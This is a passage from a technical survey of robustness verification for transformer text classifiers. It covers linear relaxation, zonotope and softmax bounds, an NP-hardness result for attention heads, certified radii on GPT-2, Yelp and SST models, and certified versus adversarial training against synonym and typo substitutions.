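and every member of this family has the same, smallest possible average error. The other family starts from a curved bound, $st \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(s+t)^2 - 1$. This bound is convex, so any plane tangent to it also lies below the product. The curved bound itself has an average error of two thirds of $r_x r_y$, compared with $r_x r_y$ for the best planes.

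The tangent planes can't give a tighter bound than the interpolated ones, though. A tangent with slope $k$ is $-1 - k^2/2 + k(s+t)$. If $k$ lies between −1 and 1, the interpolated plane with $\alpha = k$ is higher by $k^2/2$ everywhere. For steeper tangents, one of the two original planes is at least as high on the whole rectangle. This fits the experiments, where the interpolated planes usually certified more. The tangents did better on some sentences, presumably because the optimiser isn't guaranteed to find the best settings for either family. Huang and colleagues report that one query at a fixed radius on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds with optimised planes, against at most 21 seconds with fixed ones.

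Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, came to the same interpolated planes by another route. Call the two lower planes $A$ and $B$. The larger of them at each point is a tighter bound than either alone, but it has a crease, and carrying both planes through every product would make their number grow exponentially. The larger one can also be written with a ReLU:

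$$\max(A, B) = A + \mathrm{ReLU}(B - A)$$

Verifiers have long bounded ReLU from below by a line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting this line gives the interpolated plane $(1-\alpha)A + \alpha B$. Methods for tuning ReLU bounds can therefore be applied to attention.

Liu and colleagues tried two of these methods. One is a quick rule that selects $B$ if the range of $B - A$ extends further above zero than below, and $A$ otherwise. It takes 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as using fixed planes. But their formula computes this range from the same separate intervals for $x$ and $y$ that define the planes, and a range computed that way always extends equally far above and below zero. The rule can make a meaningful choice only if the verifier has tighter information about $B - A$.

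The other method optimises all the values of $\alpha$ together by gradient descent on the margin. In one Yelp example, the fixed planes gave a negative bound on the margin, and the optimiser raised it above zero after about 800 steps. The search for the largest certifiable radius took 33 to 97 times as long as with fixed planes. For a six-layer classifier of short film-review sentences, the search took an average of 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds.

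### Zonotopes

Zonotopes record dependence differently. The verifier writes every number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Numbers that depend on the same part of the input share noise terms. If $q = 1 + 0.1e_1$ and $k = 1 - 0.1e_1$, their sum is exactly 2, and their product is

$$qk = 1 - 0.01e_1^2$$

which lies in [0.99, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.81, 1.21] for the same product. Affine layers are exact, because they only rescale and add the noise terms. After a product, the verifier has to replace squares and cross terms such as $e_1e_2$ with fresh noise terms, and the list grows as the calculation moves through the network.

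Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues built DeepT, a zonotope verifier for transformers, in 2021. An ordinary zonotope can describe a box but not a ball, so DeepT adds groups of noise terms whose combined size is limited. It calculates only forward. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepT doesn't certify more than the backward method of Shi and colleagues, but it is considerably more efficient.

DeepT also requires the attention weights to add up to 1. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, note that the 2020 verifier did not use this condition, even though it is simple and linear.

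### Bounding the softmax as a whole

Shi and colleagues break the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and enclose each nonlinear step separately. The errors of these steps accumulate. Wei and colleagues bound the softmax as one function instead, using curved bounds. One of their lower bounds replaces each exponential in the denominator with its chord. The chord lies above the exponential, so the denominator grows and the fraction shrinks:

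$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \ge \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_j \mathrm{chord}_j(s_j)}$$

Their best upper bound comes from taking the logarithm of the softmax first, and they proved that it is always at least as tight as the earlier linear bound. The lower bound above, for three or more tokens, was tighter than their simpler alternative in all but rare cases in numerical tests. For two tokens they use a different lower bound, which they proved is always at least as tight as that alternative. Curved bounds suit verifiers that use convex optimisation, but linear verifiers must use tangents to them. GaLileo, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues published in 2024, fits linear bounds directly to functions of many variables such as the softmax.

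In a backward pass, a verifier needs the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, $\sum_j c_j a_j$, and rarely the individual attention weights $a_j$. The coefficients $c_j$ come from the layers above and from bounds on the value vectors. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this problem exactly when each attention score may vary freely within its own interval. If all other scores stay fixed, the sum always moves in one direction as a single score rises, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves $2^K$ combinations for $K$ tokens. The paper then shows that the scores with the smallest coefficients belong at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends. Only the number of scores at their upper ends is unknown, which leaves $K + 1$ candidates to check, or 129 for 128 tokens.

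In the two-token example, the coefficients are 1 for the first token and at least 1.8 for the second. The second coefficient is larger, so the sum is smallest when the second score is at its lower end, 1.8. The second weight is then 0.690 and the first is 0.310, since the two must add up to 1:

$$0.310 \times 1 + 0.690 \times 1.8 = 1.552$$

This is the exact minimum, which IBP missed because its two weights didn't add up to 1.

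Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can do better if it uses only the score intervals and the coefficients. The remaining error comes from dependencies that the intervals leave out, such as one between a token's score and its value. Suppose the second token still has score $x$ but now has value $4 - x$. The true minimum is then 1.615, at $x = 2.2$. The method still returns 1.552, because it combines the lowest weight, which occurs at $x = 1.8$, with the lowest value, which occurs at $x = 2.2$.

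The method was tested on image classifiers that read a picture as a sequence of patches, but not on text. On one task with handwritten zeros and ones, it raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20% to 78%.

### When the exact answer is within reach

Ataei gives a theory, which these verifiers lack, of how far a bound can be from the true value for a single attention head with fixed weights. Each token's vector may vary within its own set. Projecting the head's output onto a fixed direction gives one number, $\sum_j a_j h_j$, where $h_j$ is the value of token $j$ in that direction. The aim is to find the maximum of this sum.

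The softmax on its own is easy to handle, as the sorting argument shows, although researchers often regard it as the main obstacle. The difficulty lies in the score, which multiplies a query by a key. When both vary within boxes, every coordinate can be pushed to either end of its range. Ataei constructs a head from the edges of an arbitrary graph so that choosing these ends divides the graph's nodes into two groups. The largest possible score then gives the largest number of edges that can run between the groups. Computing this number, the maximum cut, is NP-hard, so computing the head's worst case is too. The construction needs only two tokens with fixed values.

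Approximation does not always help either. If the score between the two tokens can move over a range of between 1.12 and 2, then, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always keep its error within 1/200 of the output's range. These results concern worst-case heads, and trained heads may be easier. They also assume that tokens vary within boxes, and the general question is still open for tokens that vary within balls.

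Fixing the query makes the problem easy. The output is a ratio of two sums, and asking whether it can reach some number $\lambda$ is the same as asking whether

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0$$

is possible. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token only. The algorithm can choose the best version of each token separately, add up the terms, and narrow down $\lambda$ until the sum is zero. It also finds an input that reaches the worst case, so the calculation doubles as a perfect attack on the head. For a lower limit it uses the smallest terms instead. In the original two-token example, $\lambda = 1.552$ and $x = 1.8$ give terms of −1.50 and 1.50, which confirms the minimum.

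When each word can be replaced only by words from a list, the worst case is easy to compute for any query. The algorithm solves one fixed-query problem for each word allowed at the query position and takes the worst result. For a text of 100 words with nine options each, it computes about 8,000 attention scores, even though the text has about $10^{95}$ possible rewrites.

So for synonym lists, much of the looseness in a single first-layer head is avoidable. The result doesn't carry over directly to a classifier. After the first block, each vector mixes information from many words, so the tokens no longer vary independently over short lists. A block also sums the outputs of several heads, and the rewrite that is worst for one head may not be worst for another.

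### What second-order accuracy means

Where no exact method is available, bounds can be compared by how fast their error shrinks as the perturbation set gets smaller. Let $\rho$ be the radius within which the tokens may move. For small $\rho$, the range of the head's output is roughly proportional to $\rho$. A bound is accurate to first order if its error is at most proportional to $\rho$, and to second order if its error is at most proportional to $\rho^2$. Halving the radius then divides the error by about two for a first-order bound and about four for a second-order bound.

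The altered two-token example, with value $4 - x$, shows why a first-order bound is unsatisfactory. For $x$ within 0.2 of 2, the bound from score intervals is off by 0.063, which is 29% of the output's range. Within 0.1, it is off by 0.035, or 33% of the range. As the radius shrinks further, both the error and the range shrink, and their ratio approaches 37%. With a second-order bound, this ratio would shrink towards zero. Reducing the error a hundredfold requires a radius about ten times smaller with a second-order method and about a hundred times smaller with a first-order one.

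Ataei constructs a second-order bound by keeping track of which weights go with which values. The method treats each product of two uncertain quantities, such as an attention weight and a token's displacement, as an unknown in its own right, and arranges these unknowns in a matrix. A matrix of genuine products $\xi_i \xi_j$ never has a negative eigenvalue. Imposing this condition, together with limits that tie each attention weight to its score, gives a convex problem that standard software can solve. If $r$ is the solution and $p^*$ the true worst case, then

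$$0 \le r - p^* \le K\rho^2$$

for small enough $\rho$. The constant $K$ depends on the head's weights, the size of the token vectors and the spread of their values, but not directly on the length of the text. A two-token counterexample shows that the error really can shrink this slowly, so a better analysis of the same method could not improve the exponent.

The solver returns approximate solutions, and an answer even slightly below the true worst case would make the proof invalid. In a preliminary run, the answer was too low for 230 of 60,154 small problems. Ataei therefore converts each answer into a slightly weaker bound that holds even if the solver has not quite finished.

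### The cost of bounding one operation at a time

Linear relaxation encloses each nonlinear operation separately, which makes the bounds looser. For example, at the centre of the rectangle, where $s = t = 0$, the true value of $st$ is 0, but the interpolated lower bound $-1 + \alpha(s+t)$ is −1 for every choice of $\alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ tilts the plane without raising its centre. Every product and every curved function introduces a gap like this, and the verifier adds the gaps up, even though no single input may be the worst case for all of them at once.

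In a simple case, $u^2 + v^2$ is at most 1 for points $(u, v)$ in a disc of radius 1. A verifier that treats $u^2$ and $v^2$ separately must allow 1 for each, so its bound is 2, which is too large by a factor of 2. This factor grows with the number of coordinates. Ataei gives a factor of 767 for the variance inside GPT-2's layer normalisation, which has 768 coordinates.

The same analysis on whole blocks of GPT-2 isolated the part of the output that a linear approximation misses. For this part, the theory predicts that separate bounds are too large by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as predicted. The factor of 140 doesn't apply to the whole output, which also has a linear part that CROWN handles well.

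Better planes can still improve a proof through several layers, because their slopes affect the errors that later operations pass back. On single heads, optimising the slopes lowered CROWN's median error by 13% to 22%, but optimising for longer reduced it almost no further. When Ataei varied the number of steps between 20 and 500, the result of the comparison with the new bound changed by less than 0.1%.

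### Measurements on GPT-2

The main test covered all 144 attention heads of the small GPT-2, with five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token's normalised vector could move by a set fraction of its length, and the methods had to bound the head's output along its original direction. The table gives the median overshoot as a share of the range of outputs the perturbation can produce, so 0.10 means that a bound exceeded the worst case by a tenth of that range. The worst case is exact when the query is fixed, but when the query varies it is the worst output that a search found.

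| Query | Allowed movement | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with optimised slopes | Ataei's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Fixed | 2% | 16.8 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Varying | 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

Ataei's bound was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The advantage was largest when the query varied, which is also the difficult case in theory. CROWN's error shrank at a second-order rate too, although nobody has proved that it must. So in these tests the new method mainly reduced the size of the error and didn't change how fast it shrank.

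CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case. The new bound took a median of 10 seconds when the query was fixed and 22 seconds when it varied. These times are for the fifth token of a prompt, where the head attends to only five tokens. At the thirteenth token, a case with a varying query took more than six minutes.

All these figures describe single heads, but a classifier's label depends on all its heads and on the feed-forward layers and normalisations between them. Ataei leaves the extension through several layers to future work. The radii are also small for text. The guarantee is informative only while the attention scores change little, which in GPT-2 means that a vector moves by less than about 0.4% of its length. Swapping a word for a synonym will usually move it much further.

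### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound splits the perturbation set when a bound is too loose. It discards every part whose bound already proves robustness, splits the part with the worst bound, and repeats. Given enough time, it can make a sound but incomplete method complete, provided the bounds become exact as the parts shrink.

Splitting the input is impractical in 768 dimensions, so Ataei splits the interval of a single attention score, which separates inputs where a token receives a low score from those where it receives a high one. With 24 solver runs per head and a movement of 1%, the median gap between the bound and the worst output found fell from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. If the query varies, splitting scores can leave an error that further splits don't remove, because the score doesn't capture how the query and key move together.

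At 22 seconds per run, the 24 runs for one head take about nine minutes. Running all 144 heads one after another would take 21 hours for one position in one prompt. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured 268 to 395 seconds per trial for a general branch-and-bound verifier on small attention models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for CROWN. In the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially, and the hardness result implies that no efficient algorithm can avoid exponential growth for boxes with a varying query unless P = NP.

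## How loose the bounds are on trained transformers, and how tight they must be

Bounds for a single attention head don't show how well a verifier does on a whole classifier, because error carries over from each block to the next. For whole classifiers, researchers usually report the certified radius of a ball around the embedding of one word. To find it, Liu and colleagues start with a radius of 0.01, double it until the proof fails, and then narrow down the point of failure by binary search. For the same network and sentence, a larger certified radius means a tighter bound. The networks in these studies were trained in the ordinary way, to predict correct labels rather than to be easy to verify.

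### The baseline from 2020

Shi and colleagues trained small transformers, with one to three layers, on Yelp reviews and on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Both datasets have positive and negative labels. The transformers' layer normalisation didn't divide by the standard deviation. For each setting, they took 10 correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 tokens and computed a radius for each word in turn. For comparison, they also tried every vocabulary word in that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The table gives average Euclidean distances.

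| Network | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear relaxation | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
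| SST, 3 layers | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The interval radii are too small to be useful in practice. Near 0.1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, so the ball certified for three layers is smaller than the gap between them.

Linear relaxation does far better, but it also weakens with depth. Its certified radius falls from 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word to 14% and then 7% on Yelp, and from 69% to 50% and then 29% on SST. The distance to that word stays about the same, which suggests that the bounds loosen much faster than the networks lose robustness.

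These percentages may make the bounds look worse than they are, because the ball also contains points that match no word, and some of them may change the label at a shorter distance than any word does. The true radius of the three-layer Yelp network therefore lies between 0.072 and 1.090 on average, so the bound is too small by a factor of at most 15. Shi and colleagues note that earlier work on plain feed-forward networks left gaps of around a factor of 10.

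The certified share also depends on how distance is measured. For the one-layer Yelp network, it is 48% in Euclidean distance but only 13% in the 1-norm, which adds up the changes in all the entries. Swapping a word changes most of the 256 entries a little, and the nearest label-changing words move no entry by more than about 0.16. But a 1-norm ball of radius 1.8, the average that Shi and colleagues certified, also contains points where a single entry moves by 1.8. The verifier has to cover these points even though no word lies near them.

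The simplified normalisation makes all these results look better than they would with the standard kind. The certified radius of a two-layer Yelp network was 14% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word with simplified normalisation, but 0.016% with standard normalisation.

Loose bounds can still rank words sensibly. SST labels the sentiment of single words, so Shi and colleagues could score each word from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly positive or negative). In 100 sentences, the words with the smallest certified radius averaged 0.57, and those with the largest averaged 0.01. Ranking words by the gradient, a common measure of sensitivity, separated them less well, with averages of 0.47 and 0.40. This test used a one-layer network, where the bounds are tightest.

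### Gains since 2020

Later papers call the verifier of Shi and colleagues CROWN-BaF because it combines backward and forward passes. In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared it with their own method, which bounds the softmax as a single function. They trained networks of 3, 6 and 12 layers with the simplified normalisation and computed a radius for every word in 10 test sentences. For the narrowest SST networks, the average CROWN-BaF radius was 0.328 at 3 layers, 0.083 at 6 and 0.0037 at 12. GaLileo's averages were 0.337, 0.111 and 0.0047. Both methods took about 6, 16 and 53 seconds per word. The abstract gives a gain of up to 3.24 times, but the largest gain in the printed comparison with CROWN-BaF is 2.91 times.

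Huang and colleagues tested networks with one to three layers on 20 sentences from each dataset, with 60 word positions for Yelp and 50 for SST. Interpolating between the two planes around each product raised the average radius by between 0.3% and 10%, depending on the network and the norm. They write in their introduction of verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify, but their results support only the weaker claim that the new planes gave a larger radius in more than 85% of cases. Each radius took about 15 proofs, and a proof on three layers took up to 100 seconds, so one word could take 25 minutes.

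Their results also show why radii from different papers are hard to compare. On three-layer Yelp networks of the same design, the 2020 method certified an average radius of 0.072 in the original tests and 0.130 in theirs. The new networks and sentences changed the average more than the new planes, which raised it from 0.130 to 0.142.

Liu and colleagues ran the largest set of tests, with 1,400 tasks on 10 models. Eight of the models were transformers with up to six layers, and the other two were four-layer versions of TinyBERT, a compressed form of Google's language model BERT. In each task, one word could move within a 1-norm ball. Optimising the planes made little difference with one layer, but it enlarged the radius by up to 3.6 times with six layers and by up to about 2.7 times for TinyBERT. It gave a worse result than fixed planes in only one of the 1,400 tasks. With optimised planes,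 finding a radius for TinyBERT took an average of 281 seconds on SST and 175 on Yelp, compared with 4 and 2 seconds with fixed planes.

Those gains are best cases. Liu and colleagues also measured how much the lower bound on the margin rose at a fixed radius on a three-layer SST network. Optimised planes raised it by 0.5% on average, a tighter softmax bound by 1.2%, and both together by 1.6%.

### Does DeepT beat backward propagation?

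The documentation of the zonotope verifier *DeepT* gives average radii 28 times as large as those of the state of the art, but Huang and colleagues write that DeepT doesn't outperform backward propagation. The two statements probably refer to different baselines and depths.

DeepT's documentation lists CROWN-BaF among the methods in its experiments. CROWN-BaF's forward pass through attention loosens the bounds only slightly on small networks, but the looseness can build up in deeper networks, which have more attention layers. Zhang and colleagues also ran DeepT, and their results for Yelp networks of width 128 fit this explanation. The table shows the average Euclidean radius and the time per word.

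| Layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | DeepT | GaLileo with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 (5.6 s) | 0.181 (5.5 s) | 0.194 (24 s) | 0.216 (12 s) |
| 6 | 0.0056 (27 s) | 0.0081 (22 s) | 0.088 (48 s) | 0.078 (27 s) |
| 12 | not given | not given | 0.025 (112 s) | 0.068 (51 s) |

DeepT's radius is 1.4 times that of CROWN-BaF at three layers and 16 times at six, so a factor of 28 is plausible for some deep networks. At one to three layers, the depths Huang and colleagues studied, DeepT has little room to improve. The first two methods and the last two may have been tested on different random samples of sentences. But when Zhang and colleagues grouped sentences by length, the six-layer CROWN-BaF radius varied only between 0.0047 and 0.010, so sampling is unlikely to explain a factor of 16.

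The same reading also reconciles Huang and colleagues' claim that DeepT is more efficient than backward propagation with the table, where DeepT is slower than CROWN-BaF. A fully backward method is several times slower than CROWN-BaF, so DeepT can fall between them in speed.

A factor of 28 also doesn't imply a large radius. At six layers, CROWN-BaF's certified radius is so small that one 16 times as large is only 0.088.

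### The size of model within reach

The largest text classifier in these tests is a 12-layer SST network of width 512 from Zhang and colleagues. Its blocks contain roughly 14 million weights, assuming the attention heads divide the width as usual. Meta's prompt filter, with 86 million parameters, is about six times as large. TinyBERT, the only tested model whose design comes from a widely used language model, has fewer than 5 million weights in its blocks.

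Verifiers can process a 12-layer text classifier from the embeddings to the logits, but they can guarantee robustness only to tiny perturbations. GaLileo certified an average radius of 0.011 for the 12-layer network, perturbing one word at a time, and took 72 seconds per word. Shi and colleagues left out BERT in 2020 because nobody could verify it tightly. Huang and colleagues still left out larger pre-trained models in 2026, citing the limits of verification techniques and of their hardware.

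A deployer that has already fixed its perturbation set, such as a clinic, needs only one proof per message, which takes less time than searching for a radius. If a search takes about 15 proofs, as it did for Huang and colleagues, one proof on the 12-layer network would take around 5 seconds.

### How much error a proof can tolerate

Let $m^*$ be the true smallest margin over the perturbation set and $e$ the error of the bound. The verifier computes $L = m^* - e$, so it issues a certificate exactly when

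$$e < m^*$$

No single level of tightness is therefore enough for every input. Suppose four messages have true smallest margins of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4. A verifier with an error of 0.5 certifies the first two. Reducing the error to 0.4 certifies no more messages, but reducing it to 0.2 adds the third. No verifier can certify the fourth, because some allowed rewrite changes its label. A 1.6% improvement in the bound helps only with inputs that had narrowly failed.

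The margin and the error both depend on the radius. For example, if the margin at the original text is 2, the true worst-case margin falls by 2 per unit of distance, and the computed bound falls by 20, then the true radius is 1 and the certified radius is 0.1. At a distance of 0.3, the true worst-case margin is still 1.4, but the bound is −4, an error of 5.4. A better verifier would have to remove about three quarters of that error to certify the classifier there. In real transformers, the error tends to grow faster than in this example because the looseness of each product rises with the square of the radius.

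### Reaching the substitutes

A certified ball protects against a substitute word only if it contains the word's embedding. Many studies define synonyms by distance. *S-GBT* (2026), for instance, takes a word's $k$ nearest neighbours within a set Euclidean distance in an embedding space. If synonyms had a typical distance, it would be a convenient minimum for the certified radius.

No single figure for the distance between synonyms can hold for all classifiers, because the scale of an embedding table is arbitrary. If an engineer multiplies every embedding by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, the classifier computes the same labels, but every distance is ten times as large. Training also changes the scale. In the one-layer Yelp networks of Shi and colleagues, the nearest label-changing word was about 1 away with simplified normalisation and about 15 with the standard kind. The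 distances to synonyms must therefore be measured in the embedding table of the classifier under test. None of the studies above compares these distances with its certified radii, and Liu and colleagues concede that a ball around a word may contain few meaningful words.

The distance to the nearest label-changing word gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose, for illustration, that synonyms lie half as far away, which on Yelp would put them about 0.5 from the original word. The one-layer radius of 0.483 would fall just short of them, and the three-layer radius of 0.072 would have to grow about sevenfold to reach them. On SST, the one-layer and two-layer radii would reach or nearly reach them.

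If only one word can change and it has eight permitted substitutes, running the classifier on all eight shows whether the prediction is robust, so no proof is needed. Single-word radii are useful for measuring how loose the bounds are, but a certificate becomes valuable only when many words can change together and there are too many combinations to try.

The requirements then rise quickly. Linear relaxation ends with a bound in which each changed word $k$ subtracts its distance $d_k$ times a coefficient. If the coefficients stayed the same however many words changed, and $r_k$ were the certified radius for word $k$ alone, the proof would succeed when

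$$\sum_k \frac{d_k}{r_k} < 1$$

Changed words share the available margin, so two words of equal radius can each move half as far as either could alone. Shi and colleagues measured roughly this drop. Letting two words move instead of one reduced the average radius from 0.149 to 0.078 on the two-layer Yelp network and from 0.173 to 0.083 on the three-layer SST network, although the two-word tests used shorter sentences.

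By the same rule, if all 20 words of a message could change, each could move only a twentieth as far, so a one-word radius of 0.072 would shrink to 0.0036. The rule is probably optimistic, since a larger perturbation set also loosens the bounds at every later layer. When Zhang and colleagues let the five words with the smallest individual radii move together in three-layer networks, the radius was 0.047 on SST and 0.022 on Yelp, compared with single-word averages of 0.337 and 0.181.

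A verifier that works directly with a list of synonyms doesn't have to cover the empty space in a ball, but it still has to keep its error below the smallest margin. DeepT accepts such lists. Its documentation reports a high success rate on long sentences in which every word may change, and estimates that checking every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. Brute force would therefore have been slow but feasible for those sentences, while it is impossible for the $10^{31}$ rewrites of a typical IMDB review.

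### Sorting out the failures

A failed proof does not show whether the classifier is fragile or the bound is too loose. A lower bound of −0.2 could belong to a safe message whose true smallest margin is 0.4 or to an unsafe one whose true smallest margin is −0.1, and the bound is tighter for the unsafe message.

Attacking the same inputs can separate some of these cases. If a verifier certifies 40 of 100 messages and an attack changes the label of 35 others, the remaining 25 are undecided.

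When the perturbation region is a ball around an embedding, it helps to run two attacks. One searches the whole ball, including points that match no word, and the other tries only the real words inside it. Their combined results suggest what to do when a proof fails.

| Search of the whole ball | Search of real words | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes | Label changes | The classifier is fragile on actual text, and a tighter bound can't help |
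| Label changes | No change found | No sound verifier can certify the ball, but a proof over a list of words may succeed |
| No change found | No change found | The bound may be too loose, or the attacks too weak |

Shi and colleagues searched only real words, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from points between words that change the label. A gradient-based search of the ball would narrow this down, because the distance to any label change it finds is an upper bound on the true radius.

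Only messages in the last row are worth a slower proof. In the example above, a deployer could attack all 100 messages first, run a fast verifier on the 65 that survive, and use the optimised planes only on the 25 that remain undecided. At the average times Liu and colleagues measured for radius searches on TinyBERT and SST, the fast verifier would take about five minutes and the optimised planes about two hours.

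## Training classifiers so that they can be certified

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by changing the network rather than tightening the verifier. It adds the verifier's bound to the loss, the number that training minimises. However, the resulting network usually labels unaltered text less accurately.

### The bound as part of the loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is small when the correct class has a much higher logit than the others. For certified training, a verifier runs IBP on the perturbation set around each training text. It then assembles the worst conceivable logits $\hat z$, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Training minimises

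$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell(f(x), y) + \kappa\,\ell(\hat z, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ the correct label, and $\kappa$ a weight between 0 and 1. The second term is at least as large as the loss on any allowed rewrite. The interval rules consist of simple arithmetic, minima and maxima, so gradient descent can reduce this term like any other loss. Jia and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.8 for film reviews, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

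Two networks can compute the same function and have different interval bounds. Suppose that, across a word's synonyms, one embedding entry $a$ lies in [−1, 1] and another entry $b$ lies in [0.9, 1.1], and that the margin is $2b$. One network computes $a+b$ and $a-b$ and subtracts the second from the first. Interval arithmetic puts these two numbers in [−0.1, 2.1] and [−2.1, 0.1], so it puts the margin in [−0.2, 4.2], and the proof fails because that interval includes negative values. Another network computes $b$ twice and adds the results, which puts the margin in [1.8, 2.2], and the proof succeeds.

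If $b = 1$ in the original text, both networks have an ordinary loss of 0.13. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the mixed loss is 0.66 for the first network and 0.15 for the second. Gradient descent on the mixed loss therefore favours weights that don't rely on large quantities cancelling out, and those weights give tight intervals.

A network can also reduce the second term by making its output depend less on its input. If the output doesn't depend on the input at all, the intervals have zero width. The ordinary term discourages this, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms.

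### Widening the boxes gradually

Early in training, full-sized boxes produce bounds too loose to be much help. Jia and colleagues therefore shrink each box towards the original word by a factor $\epsilon$:

$$\underline{x}_{ij} \leftarrow \phi(x_i)_j - \epsilon\,\big(\phi(x_i)_j - \underline{x}_{ij}\big)$$

and they treat the upper limit in the same way. Here $x_i$ is the original word at position $i$. In the earlier example, "film" had 0.2 in its first entry and its box ran from 0.2 to 0.7. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the box runs only from 0.2 to 0.25. Over the first 40 passes through the reviews, $\epsilon$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 for the convolutional network.

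Using full boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy on development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for this network, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a simpler model that averages word vectors. Raising $\kappa$ gradually along with the box size brought no benefit, as the two models reached 74.5% and 69.8% with a constant $\kappa$.

Certified accuracy also depends on where words lie in embedding space. Jia and colleagues passed fixed, pre-trained word vectors through a learned layer and drew the boxes around its outputs. Without this layer, or with boxes drawn before it, they couldn't get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy. After certified training, the layer narrowed the boxes, relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, for 78.2% of words with substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

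### Certified training against training on attacks

Certified training raised the convolutional network's certified accuracy on IMDB to 74.2%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The certified accuracy of the attention-based model for pairs of sentences rose from 1.4% to 72.4%.

The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which an attack searches for a damaging rewrite at each step and the network trains on what it finds. In their 2019 experiments, Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on texts short enough to check every allowed rewrite, which gives the true robust accuracy. They used sentences from film reviews and AG News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic. Each typo replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key, and the attack used gradients to choose which symbols to change. The table gives percentages for up to three changes in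 the film sentences and up to two in the news texts.

| Texts and changes | Training | Unaltered text | Under attack | All rewrites checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, typos | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Film, typos | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Film, typos | Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Film, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Film, synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
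| Film, synonyms | Certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| News, typos | Ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| News, typos | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| News, typos | Certified | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

For typos in film sentences, adversarial training does far worse than certified training when every possible version is checked, although it does slightly better when only the attack is run. For example, the attack failed to find that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changes the label. A film sentence has up to 1.4 million versions with three typos, but only about 5,100 with three synonyms. With so few synonym versions to cover, adversarial training came within two points of certified training.

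### Transformers and the number of substitutions

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended linear relaxation to networks of any structure and used it for training as well as for proofs. Their text classifier was a one-layer transformer with four heads and vectors of length 64, and its normalisation, like that of Shi and colleagues, didn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained it on SST-2, the two-class version of the SST film sentences, with each sentence cut to 32 tokens.

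Their specification allows at most $\delta$ words to change at once. Linear relaxation can use this limit because its final bound adds up one contribution per word. The verifier finds how far the worst substitute for each word lowers the bound, and subtracts only the $\delta$ largest drops. If the possible drops are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, allowing two substitutions lowers the bound by 0.8. Xu and colleagues reach the same answer by dynamic programming, which builds up the minimum word by word.

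The table shows accuracy on unaltered text and certified accuracy for different limits, in percent.

| Training | Proof | Unaltered | 1 word | 2 words | 4 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | Linear relaxation | 82.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 41.3 | 38.7 |
| Certified, intervals only | Intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
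| Certified, linear relaxation then intervals | Linear relaxation | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Certified for one word, linear relaxation throughout | Linear relaxation | 79.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 73.9 |

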